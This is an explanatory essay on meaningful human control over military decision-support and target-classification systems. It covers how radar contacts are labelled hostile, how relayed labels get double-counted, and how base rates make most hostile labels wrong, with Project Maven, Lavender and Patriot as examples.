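# Meaningful Human Control over Military Decision-Support and Classification Systems

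## What these systems do and why control over them is disputed

Military decision-support systems are computer programs that gather information, analyse it or recommend a course of action to a person, who then decides. They do not fire weapons themselves. Some also classify what the sensors detect as, for example, friendly, hostile, civilian or military. On a warship, for instance, the radar detects an object in the air, called a contact, and follows it until it becomes a track. Software compares the track's behaviour with stored rules and puts a hostile symbol on the display. The officer in charge of air defence sees the symbol but not what went into it, and has perhaps a few minutes to decide whether to fire or wait. A correct label may save the ship. If the label is a false hostile, meaning that the contact is really friendly, neutral or civilian, the officer may shoot down an airliner,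 believing that the ship is under attack.

Calling such software "non-lethal" means only that the software itself applies no force. The term means something different for rubber bullets, which police hope will hurt without killing. The software's output may still lead to force, and in the example the label is nearly all of the officer's justification for firing. A label may also come from a person. An analyst may have typed it into a database years earlier, and an officer who sees only that entry is hardly better placed to judge it than one who sees only an algorithm's result.

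### What reaches the screen

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) divides what decision-support systems do into describing, predicting and recommending. One program may do any or all of these. A classification system is a decision-support system that assigns a category to something the sensors have detected, like the software behind the hostile symbol.

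Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that armed forces have used computerised aids for decades, including in air defence, so the practice did not begin with artificial intelligence. Older programs follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output; one example the researchers give is a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer programs extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and users often find it hard to trace how such a program reached its output. The researchers are wary of the word "support" because it presupposes that the software helps.

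For anyone following a label towards a strike, the useful distinction is what the person at the screen receives.

The least directive output is a shared map showing who is where on the battlefield. Ukrainian forces use two home-grown systems, Kropyva and GIS Arta, that combine radar data, drone footage and other sources and pass Russian positions to artillery units in real time. Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, reports that they are nicknamed "artillery Uber". Such a map may not recommend any action, but a gun crew that fires at a marked position still relies on a person's or system's judgment that the enemy is there.

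An identity label is narrower in scope and specifies what a particular contact, vehicle, building or person is. The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in 2017 to run image-recognition software over drone video that analysts had previously watched by eye. By 2019, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the US had gathered more than 4 million hours of such video in the Middle East. An analyst working 2,000 hours a year would need about 2,000 years to watch it all once, which largely explains why armed forces want this software whatever its faults.

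A threat ranking puts contacts or people in order of danger or importance. The US National Security Agency's Skynet program reportedly took records from Pakistan's mobile phone network, looked for patterns of travel and contact, and scored each individual, giving high scores to suspected couriers of terrorist organisations. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that a program like this was probably only one part of how the US identified targets. Unlike a single label, a ranking steers attention, so that people examine the top entries and may never reach those at the bottom.

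Finally, in target recommendation, the software proposes a person, object or site to attack, sometimes along with a weapon to use. Maven has grown in this direction, and its current interface, the Maven Smart System, highlights potential targets. Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems are harder to classify. Nadibaidze thinks their makers may have intended them as databases for intelligence analysts, but that the Israeli military appears to have used them in Gaza to validate targets. If so, their role changed because people used the output differently, which would not have required any change to the code.

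These outputs build on one another. Before software (or the staff who run it) can recommend a target, it must classify the target and rank it above others. Someone who receives only the recommendation may be unable to tell which of those earlier judgements was unreliable.

The case for these systems is serious. Blanchard and Bruun describe the aim as better, faster and more consistent human decisions, achieved by sparing analysts from working through more data than anyone can take in. Some commentators also expect better estimates of civilian harm, for instance from software that maps critical infrastructure. Without a label from the system, an officer would have to decide whether to fire with much less information.

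### How little may separate a recommendation from an autonomous attack

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It does not have to contain artificial intelligence, and some people count landmines as an example. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, treats these weapons and decision-support systems as separate concerns. With decision support, it worries about unreliable outputs and people relying on them too heavily.

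Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by how an error leads to injury. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

How much of a barrier a human operator provides depends on what the operator does. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has two modes, which use the same radar, software, missile and label. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and a human operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the selected target by itself. If a crew in manual mode approves every engagement the system proposes, within seconds and with no other information, the system shoots down the same aircraft as it would in auto-fire mode,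 only after a short delay and with the crew's formal approval.

We can infer little from an operator's presence unless we know whether that operator would have refused any of the tracks the system might plausibly get wrong. An operator with a second source of information, time to consult it and permission to say no might refuse many of them. Blanchard and Bruun call an operator who lacks these a passive approver, and Nadibaidze cites accounts of Israeli personnel who appeared to "rubber stamp" targets within seconds. Those accounts come from investigative journalism about one war, so they do not establish how people generally behave with such systems.

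### Where the phrase "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of concern about how little separates a system that reports targets from one that attacks them. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft that imagined a drone searching an area for a given type of target and reporting what it found to a supervisor, who would authorise the attack. The ministry wrote that it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire on the basis of its own sensors. It thought this could be lawful, but expected testing to be slow and very expensive and the legal judgements to be hard for a machine. In March 2013 a defence minister nevertheless assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. The next month Article 36, a British campaign group, set the two statements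 side by side in *Killer Robots* (2013) and asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces earlier talk of human control to a 2010 statement by a group of experts in Berlin and a 2012 US directive, and credits Article 36 with the full phrase.

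The timing tied the phrase "meaningful human control" to weapons. In November 2013 the 117 states then party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, agreed to hold a meeting on autonomous weapons. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, called it the first intergovernmental meeting on the subject. It took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, and its mandate, given in UNODA's *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, covered only "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The campaign group Article 36 had prepared a memorandum for the November 2013 delegates, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). Its key question was what counts as meaningful human control over individual attacks "in the operation of AWS" (autonomous weapon systems).

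There was a legal reason for the framing as well. The law of war places its duties on people who plan or decide upon an attack, and they must judge each attack in the circumstances of the time. Article 36 (2016) feared that a weapon roaming widely for a long time would stretch the notion of "an attack" until one human judgement covered events that nobody had foreseen. A classification display makes no attack, however widely it searches, so it raises no such problem. For a similar reason decision support was not a formal topic in the UN talks when Nadibaidze wrote about them after the UN summit of September 2024: in theory, a human still makes the targeting decision. (Official positions have moved somewhat since 2025.)

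But meaningful human control was always about more than machines that fire. In 2013 Article 36 listed among its requirements for control information on why any specific object "has been suggested as a target for attack", and a decision-support system often makes that suggestion. The memorandum to the Geneva delegates gave the example of a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else. By 2016 Article 36 had made this one of the concept's two premises: someone who presses the button on a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Read literally, that premise applies better to the officer at the radar display than to a robot. UNIDIR had already asked in 2014 whether meaningful human control is as necessary when armed forces collect intelligence and identify targets as when they decide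 to attack.

### The steps from finding a target to striking it

UNIDIR's question matters because the decision to attack comes late. The targeting process comprises the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual of American joint doctrine, sets out six phases:

1. The commander states objectives and gives guidance on priorities.
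2. Staff examine possible targets and put them in order of priority.
3. Planners work out which weapons or other means suit each target.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces.
5. Units plan the mission in detail and carry it out.
6. Analysts assess the effect.

The phases can overlap, and the results of the last feed back into the first. The fifth phase includes a shorter sequence for targets that turn up during operations: find the target, fix its location, track it, choose how to deal with it, engage it, and assess the results. Doctrine writers call this dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, planners identify and locate the target in advance, often by days or weeks. The officer with the radar contact goes through something like the short sequence in minutes, without the planning that goes into a deliberate strike.

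Autonomous weapons act only in the execution phase. Blanchard and Bruun show that decision-support systems can be used before, during and after that phase, though they regard their use in setting a campaign's overall goals as more an aspiration than current practice. Much of the basis for a strike therefore takes shape before any commander approves it. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote an estimate from Merel Ekelhof's research on targeting that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. By the fourth phase of targeting, the file may already identify a building as a barracks or a school, and the commander is likely to be focusing on weapons, timing and expected civilian harm.

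The war with Iran shows the scale that military targeting has reached. The United States and Israel began their strikes on 28 February 2026. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a Royal United Services Institute paper by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), cites reports of nearly 900 American strikes in the first 12 hours, or about one every 48 seconds. This rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and planners can prepare a deliberate strike long in advance. The paper attributes the tempo to decades of accumulated data. But the older the data, the further removed the person who approves a strike is from the person or system that first decided what the target was. The paper also mentions a similar ambition in Europe, where one general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day.

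Nadibaidze reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, while director of the US agency that runs Maven, called the Maven Smart System a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". This is probably right about who gives the order. The dispute is about whether giving the order is enough for a human to control the use of force when a machine has already classified the contact as hostile or the building as military, and the human takes that classification as given. Control cannot reasonably require a person to check everything personally, since commanders have always relied on scouts, analysts and maps. But it seems just as wrong to count any press of a button as control. Rival accounts differ over what, between these two extremes, a person must know and be able to do.

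## How a contact is labelled friendly or hostile

Sensors, software and crew usually go through several steps before a hostile symbol appears on an air-defence display. They detect an object, follow it as a track, collect evidence of its identity, combine that evidence, assign a label and share it with other units. The steps overlap, because evidence keeps arriving after the first label and a ship may receive a label over a data link before its own radar detects anything. Taking the steps in order still helps to locate errors, because a mistake at one step normally passes to the next as if it were correct data.

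### From an echo to a track

Sensors detect objects from energy such as radar echoes, radio emissions, sound or light. A detected object is called a contact, and at first nobody knows whose it is. Birds, rain and waves also return echoes, so engineers set a threshold below which the software discards a signal. A low threshold fills the screen with objects of no interest, but a high one hides small aircraft. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024) warns that drones do not always give a clear radar signature, and that cruise missiles are hard to track because they are fast, manoeuvrable and small on radar. An undetected object gets no label, and a crew can easily assume that an area is safe because the screen shows nothing there.

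One radar sweep gives one position. To turn a series of positions into a track, the software must match new echoes to earlier ones. The display then shows the track as a numbered line with a speed, a heading and a history. When two aircraft pass close to each other, their track numbers may swap, leaving each aircraft with the other's label. In its glossary, NATO (2019) uses the term "contact lost" for a target that the sensors have temporarily stopped detecting but operators believe is still within range. If a contact then appears near the predicted position, a program or a person has to decide whether it is the same aircraft.

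Matching reports from different kinds of sensor is harder still. *Object Recognition and Identification Using ESM Data* (2016) deals with electronic support measures, which are receivers that pick up other people's radars and radios. Their reports may not include a location, so the software may have to match them by other features. Larger ships, for instance, carry different emitters and have different maximum speeds. A wrong match is especially damaging because every later step then concerns a different object. For example, the software can attribute a fighter's radar emissions to an airliner even when both sensors are working perfectly.

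### What counts as evidence of identity

The most direct evidence of an aircraft's identity is its own reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) system. A ground station, ship or another aircraft transmits a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, since an enemy without the current codes cannot produce one in time. It is not proof, because the equipment may attach a reply to the wrong track when aircraft fly close together, and an enemy may try to imitate a reply.

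A missing reply is much weaker evidence than a valid one. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) notes that IFF can identify a friend only while the transponder is switched on, and jamming may prevent it even then. An airliner replies to civil air traffic control but has no military codes, so, like an enemy bomber, it gives no valid reply to an encrypted military query. *Integrated sensing, communications, and identification for low-altitude economy* (2026), which covers civil drones, describes small tags that add an aircraft's identity to the radar echo. If no valid identity comes back, the paper likewise concludes only that the station failed to obtain one during that observation, and it recommends repeated queries, continued tracking and early warning.

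Friendly forces may also lack the right equipment. NATO's 2024 doctrine requires Mode 5, the current military version of IFF, for operating in a theatre of war. Yet in the same document, Denmark recorded that it had not fully introduced Mode 5 on all its air force and navy platforms and radars. The Netherlands recorded that it was still introducing Mode 5 and had no date for accrediting one of its main radars. Both may have caught up since. The difficulty predates Mode 5. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), an American manual, followed a November 2001 instruction to strengthen procedures for Mode 4, which Mode 5 has replaced.

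Mode 5 also provides for a "lethal interrogation" as part of the sequence leading to a shot. NATO allows it only as a measure against friendly fire and insists that it play no part in deciding what a target is. The rule makes sense because a reply at this stage is a good reason to hold fire, but a crew that took silence as confirmation of an enemy could mistake a friendly contact with a broken transponder for one.

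When an aircraft does not cooperate, operators use its signature: the shape of its radar return, the radar it carries, its sound, or its appearance on camera. Signatures are better evidence of an aircraft's type than of its allegiance. *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) includes a worked identification problem in which a neutral country in the area owns 24 F-16s. Even a confident identification of an aircraft there as an F-16 would not establish its allegiance.

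Flight behaviour helps identify an aircraft only when there are rules to compare it with. In what NATO calls procedural identification, controllers publish routes, heights, speeds and times, and compare each track with them. This works only if friendly and civil flights have coordinated their plans beforehand. American forces have used a rule under which a track that follows the procedures counts as friendly, while one that breaks them may count as hostile if nothing else positively identifies it. However, a damaged friendly aircraft or an airliner avoiding a storm could also break the procedures. A friendly drone that has lost its data link might too, because it flies a pre-programmed path that may include circling or diverting to another airfield. An enemy who learns the approved corridor can fly along it to appear friendly, and NATO asks planners to limit that opportunity.

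Other units can also help identify a contact. A pilot may see the aircraft, though NATO describes visual identification as difficult and risky and notes that gunners who aim by eye have little time to decide. Friendly units can broadcast their own identity and position over a secure data link. Another method applies one aircraft's identity to others flying in formation with it. This saves work, but an aircraft may then be attacked or spared because of how its neighbours were identified.

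An enemy can use camouflage, decoys and false transmissions to corrupt any of these kinds of evidence. This is partly why NATO says commanders cannot rely on IFF data alone and should look for at least one more source.

### Combining the evidence

According to *Object Recognition and Identification Using ESM Data*, classification is the last processing step before the operator sees anything. The method depends on the form of the evidence. If sensors supply probabilities, designers can use Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form reads:

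odds of hostile after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if hostile ÷ chance of this evidence if not hostile)

The fraction in brackets measures how strongly the evidence favours one category over the other. Enemy aircraft almost never give a valid military IFF reply, and airliners never do, so for silence the fraction between those two is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. Silence does count against "friend". If one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to reply (an invented figure), silence multiplies the odds of "hostile" relative to "friend" by about 20. A program whose only categories are friend and hostile will therefore greatly raise the odds that a silent airliner is hostile, even if every calculation is correct, because its list of categories leaves out airliners.

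Some sensors supply a list of possibilities without probabilities. A receiver may detect a radar that is fitted to three types of aircraft, for example, with no way to distinguish between them. For such cases designers often use belief functions, which can give weight to a group of possibilities without dividing it among the members. In the 2015 worked problem, the combined evidence puts a weight of 0.16 on friend alone, 0.14 on neutral alone and 0.02 on hostile alone. Most of the remaining weight is on groups, such as 0.20 on "friend or neutral". Belief in "friend" is the weight on friend alone, 0.16. Its plausibility is all the weight that does not rule out friend, 0.73. For neutral, belief is 0.14 and plausibility is 0.64.

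An analyst who saw those four numbers would realise that the evidence barely separates friend from neutral, but a display with room for one symbol cannot show this. Somebody has to choose a formula for dividing the undecided weight among the categories. In a close case that choice may determine the label, and the officer at the screen has probably never heard of the formula.

### Fixed rules and learned patterns

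Both older fixed-rule programs and newer ones that learn patterns from data can classify contacts. Engineers and officers write a fixed-rule classifier as a set of conditions. A hypothetical rule might mark a track "suspect" if it gives no valid IFF reply, lies outside every approved corridor and approaches the ship above a certain speed. For a learned classifier, developers collect examples that people have already labelled, such as thousands of pictures of tanks and lorries. A training program then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs mostly match those labels. Developers do not have to write down what distinguishes a tank from a lorry, so armed forces use learned classifiers for images, where no one has managed to write adequate rules.

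Fixed-rule systems and learned classifiers differ in what a reviewer can find out afterwards. A fixed-rule system can list the conditions that a track met, and an officer can dispute one of them, for example by pointing out that the aircraft was outside the corridor because the corridor had moved an hour earlier. But the list does not show whether the speed reading was right, and a system with hundreds of interacting rules may be impossible to follow in two minutes. A learned classifier usually returns a category and a score. Developers can add a display of the parts of the image that most affected the result, which gives a clue to how the model works but not a reason that an officer could check against the facts. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that models whose reasoning people cannot examine are ill-suited to military decisions. That would exclude much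 current image recognition, at least where a label leads directly to an attack.

Both kinds fail in conditions their designers did not anticipate. A fixed rule still applies after the reason for it has disappeared. If its designers assumed that anything slow and low was a light aircraft, the program will treat a slow, low-flying attack drone as harmless until someone rewrites the rule. The failure is at least consistent, and investigators can trace it to a specific written rule. A well-designed rule system can also return "unknown" when a track fits none of its conditions.

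A learned classifier is less predictable here. Many such models divide their score among the categories they were trained on, so even an object unlike anything in the training data receives one of those labels, sometimes with a high score. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Military Times, which recalled the case in 2026, quotes the general concerned, Daniel Simpson, as attributing the problem to the wrong training data. The overconfidence is worse than the low accuracy because a common safeguard sends only results below some confidence level, perhaps 80 per cent, to a person for review. With scores like these, that safeguard would have let the errors through unreviewed.

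That test is five years old and covered a single experimental program, so it tells us little about how accurate current models are, but the cause Simpson gave remains. Assaad and Dorsey argue that it is almost impossible to assemble a dataset covering every aspect of a battlefield, where terrain, population and the presence of civilians keep changing, and that simulation cannot fully fill the gap. According to Pentagon figures cited by Military Times, Maven's accuracy falls by more than half in bad weather. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told the same outlet that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it is more useful in large offensives against equipment in the open. This is one practitioner's estimate, but he sells autonomy and has no obvious motive to understate how well it works.

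More and better data will improve a learned classifier, and it may already outperform any set of rules in the conditions it was trained for. But the person relying on it will find it hard to tell when those conditions no longer hold. An officer can read a rule and notice that it no longer fits the theatre. To judge whether a learned model still fits, the officer would need to know what was in the training data and how today's scene differs from it, and a confidence score doesn't provide that information.

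### Seven labels, and who may say "hostile"

NATO's airspace doctrine speaks of four results: friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. The standard identities that NATO forces put on tracks are finer.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet evaluated the track |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated it, but the evidence does not settle its identity |
| Assumed friend | Probably a friend |
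| Friend | Belongs to friendly forces |
| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes friendly forces |
| Suspect | May be a threat |
| Hostile | The evidence indicates a threat |

The grades in between allow a crew to act on partial evidence without overstating it. The Estonian term base Sõnaveeb defines an "assumed friend" as something whose characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a probable friend. But the distinctions can be hard to see on the screen. American map symbols allow a purple fill for civilian aircraft and vehicles under every identity except "suspect" and "hostile", which are both red. Marking an airliner as suspect therefore removes the colour that showed it was civilian and gives it the same red as a confirmed threat.

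There is also pressure to move contacts out of the "unknown" category. According to the 2015 paper on combining evidence, forces normally have a preprogrammed response to friend, neutral or hostile, whereas "unknown" leaves them with a high-risk decision. An officer with many tracks and little time will understandably want fewer unknowns, whether or not the evidence has improved.

NATO's glossary defines a hostile track as one whose characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate that it threatens friendly forces. A hijacked airliner could therefore be labelled hostile without belonging to any enemy. According to the glossary, the label "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage". An officer with engagement authority decides separately whether to permit firing.

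Under NATO's 2024 doctrine, an identification authority decides whether a contact is hostile, using approved criteria. The joint force commander, who heads the whole operation, normally gives this authority to the commander of the air component and permits further delegation where the operation needs it and the rules of engagement allow it. The 2024 edition added AWACS, the alliance's airborne radar aircraft, as an identification authority. Both the authority and the criteria may change during an operation.

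Labelling a contact "hostile" is partly a command judgement. Sensors can establish that a track is fast, silent and heading for the fleet, but whether that is enough depends on which mistake the commander is more willing to risk. During a mass attack, a commander may accept weaker evidence, and more danger to friendly aircraft, so that no missile gets through. In quieter times, the same track might stay "unknown". A classifier cannot be right or wrong about where to set the threshold for evidence, because it only applies the one that someone has chosen.

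Some air-defence systems, including Patriot and Aegis, can apply the criteria automatically. A commander has then judged a whole class of contacts in advance, and the software assigns a particular contact to that class without anyone judging it individually. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the criteria were sensible. The American manual on the subject, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), covers combat identification but has appendices available only on a classified network.

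### How one observation comes to look like two

Once a unit has labelled a contact, it sends the track over a data link, and the same symbol appears on displays in other ships, aircraft and ground stations. NATO expects compatible data links to reduce the risk of friendly fire significantly, since a unit that cannot identify an aircraft may learn its identity from one that can. But a wrong label spreads just as fast, and a correction may reach some units late. If two units report the same aircraft in slightly different positions, it may appear as two tracks with two identities.

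The label also tends to be passed on without the evidence behind it, so a guess from an image and a pilot's close look produce the same red symbol. *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, an American standard for display symbols, provides a way to avoid this. A letter N inside a track symbol shows that a non-cooperative recognition device made the identification. An officer on another ship can then see that the label came from a signature, with all the limits of signatures, and that someone should ask about IFF.

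Losing the evidence behind a label matters most when an officer seeks confirmation, because the same evidence may be counted twice. In an example with invented numbers, a hostile aircraft is four times as likely as any other to produce a certain radar signature, and the odds that the contact is hostile start even. One report of that signature raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. A second report of equal strength, from a ship that made its own observation, raises them to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If the second ship merely relayed the first ship's label, the probability should stay at 80 per cent, because the relay adds no new observation. Belief functions have the same problem, since the usual formula for combining them also assumes separate sources. If one report puts 0.6 on hostile and leaves 0.4 undecided, counting it twice raises the 0.6 to 0.84.

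Relayed labels are the clearest case of agreement between sources that are not independent. Two analysts who consult the same out-of-date database will also agree, and two image classifiers trained on the same pictures often will too. Such sources are partly independent, but they share a weakness, and their agreement is least informative in the cases which that weakness affects. An officer can check for this by asking whether the second source would have given a different answer if the first had been wrong.

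NATO uses the word "correlation" in two senses. In intelligence work, according to the 2019 glossary, it means combining data from independent observations to make the result more reliable. In air defence, it means only establishing that an aircraft on the display is the same one that another source is reporting. NATO's instruction to correlate IFF data with at least one more source appears in air-defence guidance and does not require the other source to be independent.

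In the worst case, a label loops back to the ship that assigned it. One ship marks a track as suspect, a second ship passes the label on, and the first ship's crew then sees the track listed as suspect by another unit. They may mistake their own earlier guess for independent confirmation and upgrade the track to hostile. Network designers can prevent this by attaching the origin of each label to the track, provided that every system along the way preserves it. That condition is hard to meet in a coalition with equipment from many countries, and NATO itself considers complete interoperability unlikely.

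## How often a hostile label is wrong

Even if every unit passed on the evidence behind its labels and nobody counted a report twice, some hostile labels would be wrong. The number of wrong labels depends on the quality of the classifier and on how many hostile contacts there are to find. People tend to overlook the number of hostile contacts, although it can matter more than the classifier.

### From test results to the symbol on the screen

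Suppose a classifier has two labels, "hostile" and "harmless", where "harmless" covers friendly, neutral and civilian contacts. A hostile contact counts as a true hostile if the classifier labels it hostile, and as a false friend otherwise. A harmless contact counts as a true friend if the classifier labels it harmless, and as a false hostile otherwise.

Testers usually report sensitivity, the share of hostile contacts that the classifier labels hostile, and specificity, the share of harmless contacts that it labels harmless. They can measure both because they know what every contact in the test really was. An officer looking at a hostile symbol does not know that, and needs the share of hostile labels that are right. To find it, divide the true hostiles by all the hostile labels, true and false. Bayes' rule expresses this using the base rate, the share of all contacts that really are hostile:

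share of hostile labels that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

In an invented example, a ship's radar follows 1,000 contacts over some weeks, and 10 of them are hostile. The classifier is right 95% of the time on hostile contacts and 95% of the time on harmless ones. On average it produces these results:

| | Really hostile (10) | Really harmless (990) |
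|---|---|---|
| Labelled hostile | 9.5 true hostiles | 49.5 false hostiles |
| Labelled harmless | 0.5 false friends | 940.5 true friends |

Of the 59 hostile labels, 9.5 are right, or about 16%. Roughly five out of six mark something harmless, even though the classifier performs exactly as its makers promised. Harmless contacts are so numerous that a 5% error rate among them produces far more hostile labels than the 10 real attackers do.

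A "hostile" label is still informative, because it raises the probability that a contact is hostile from 1% to 16%. A "harmless" label is wrong only about once in 1,900 times. So the classifier is good at picking out contacts to examine more closely, but a "hostile" label alone is a poor reason to fire.

Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, does not show how often a hostile label is wrong. In the example, accuracy is 95%. A program that labelled everything harmless would score 99% and miss every attacker.

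How often the same classifier's hostile labels are right depends on the base rate, the share of contacts that are hostile. If one contact in ten is hostile, 68% of its hostile labels are right, and if half are hostile, 95% are. A manufacturer who tests it on equal numbers of hostile and harmless images can therefore truthfully report that 95% of its hostile labels were right. The figure will be lower under a busy air route on a quiet day, when nearly all contacts are harmless.

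Psychologists call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a paper on software that looks for damage in structures, gives the usual medical example of a rare disease, for which even a highly accurate test can produce many false positives. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that software for detecting network intrusions needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, revisits this warning in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and thinks it is still unclear how low the false-alarm rate has to be. In the radar example, for nine in ten hostile labels to be right, the classifier could mislabel only about one harmless contact in 940, but it mislabels one in 20.

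The problem is worst when software searches a whole population for a few people, as Skynet reportedly did with Pakistani phone users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 10 million users were couriers, and that the program found every courier but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the other users. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, and only one in 11 of the people it flagged would be a courier.

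### What a second check adds

One remedy is to check every hostile label before anyone acts on it. If a second classifier of equal quality examines the 59 contacts, and its errors are independent of the first one's, it confirms about 9 of the 9.5 true hostiles and only about 2.5 of the 49.5 false ones. About 78% of the labels that pass both checks are then correct. However, the average number of missed attackers rises from 0.5 to almost 1 in 10, because either classifier can now miss one.

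Most of the gain from human review depends on the reviewer's judgment being independent of the system's. If a reviewer keeps every correct hostile label but rejects only a tenth of the false ones, 9.5 correct and about 44.5 false labels remain, and the share that are correct rises only from 16% to about 18%. Even a careful reviewer could do this poorly, because AI errors, as *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) points out, often look plausible, and a reviewer examining the same image may be misled by the same features. We therefore learn little from knowing that a person reviewed a label unless we also know what share of false hostile labels that person usually catches.

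### How sure is sure enough

Whether 16% or 78% is enough to act on depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, C_false the cost of a wrong shot and C_miss the cost of a missed attacker. Firing goes wrong if the contact is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Holding fire goes wrong if the contact is hostile, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Firing has the lower expected cost when

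p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a wrong shot is four times as bad as a missed attacker, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and even the contacts that passed two independent checks fall just short. If a missed attacker is nine times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold drops to 10%, and the first classifier's label is enough. A commander who accepted that second weighting would fire knowing that the contact was probably harmless. Anyone who finds that result intolerable should dispute the weighting, because the arithmetic only applies it. The law also restricts attacks on doubtful targets, whatever weighting a commander chooses.

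The worked identification problem in *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* uses a low decision threshold, 0.0455, set in advance. If that threshold were used to decide whether to fire on a contact as hostile, it would imply that missing an attacker was 21 times as bad as a wrong shot.

Air defence and planned strikes need different thresholds, mainly because delay is more dangerous in air defence. A ship's crew that holds fire against a real missile may die within a minute or two, so C_miss is very high. A barracks will usually still be there tomorrow, so postponing a strike does little harm and gives analysts time to look again. If bombing the wrong building is 19 times as bad as a day's delay, planners should want 95% certainty. The formula is also too simple for many planned strikes, since it leaves out a third choice, which is to get better evidence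 first. When that choice has few drawbacks, it is often the best one, even if certainty is already above the threshold.

Location also affects both the consequences of errors and the base rate. The interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses an argument that Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, heard about a war in the Pacific. Planners would declare a section of sea a war zone and give commercial ships time to leave. They would then tolerate algorithms that detect a ship without identifying it, which they would not accept in a city. If nine contacts in ten in that zone were hostile, more than 99% of the invented classifier's hostile labels would be right. The weak point is the assumed base rate, because a fishing boat that never received the warning would still be there. Planners who are confident that everyone has left are also more likely to accept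 a false hostile label.

### What a confidence score is worth

To apply a threshold, an officer needs a trustworthy probability to compare with it. Many classifiers give a confidence score, and a classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the labels it scores at 90% should be correct.

An experimental Air Force program reported 90% confidence but was right only about a quarter of the time. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program started with images of one surface-to-surface missile, taken at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. A person would have found the task much the same, but the program's training had not prepared it for the new angle. Developers of driverless cars can fix such gaps by collecting more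 pictures of pedestrians. Pictures of an enemy's missiles from every angle are hard to get, so military developers increasingly use artificial ones.

A classifier can also lose its calibration when the share of hostile contacts changes, even if the sensor and the objects stay the same. In a test where half the contacts are hostile, a score of 95% on the invented classifier's hostile labels would be correct. At sea, where one contact in 100 is hostile, the score should be 16%. Engineers can easily correct the score if they know the new base rate, but in wartime nobody knows it, and it may change within an hour when an attack begins.

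Good calibration is not enough either. A program that gave every contact in the example a 1% chance of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone tell hostile contacts from the rest. A program can also be calibrated on average and still make serious errors for particular groups. Its scores could be too high for helicopters and too low for drones, and the two errors would cancel out in the total.

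### What the figures for Maven measured

The accuracy figure that commentators most often repeat for a real targeting system is Project Maven's, about 60%. It comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, the data showed that Maven correctly identified objects at roughly that rate, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

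The 60% figure for Maven measures how well it recognised objects in imagery, not the share of hostile labels that were right or the share of strikes that hit the right target. The published summary also doesn't specify whether Maven found 60% of the objects present or whether 60% of its identifications were correct. In the first case, the figure doesn't measure false hostile labels. Nobody can use it in Bayes' rule without knowing both the base rate and which meaning is intended. The same is true of the error rate that journalists have reported for Israel's Lavender.

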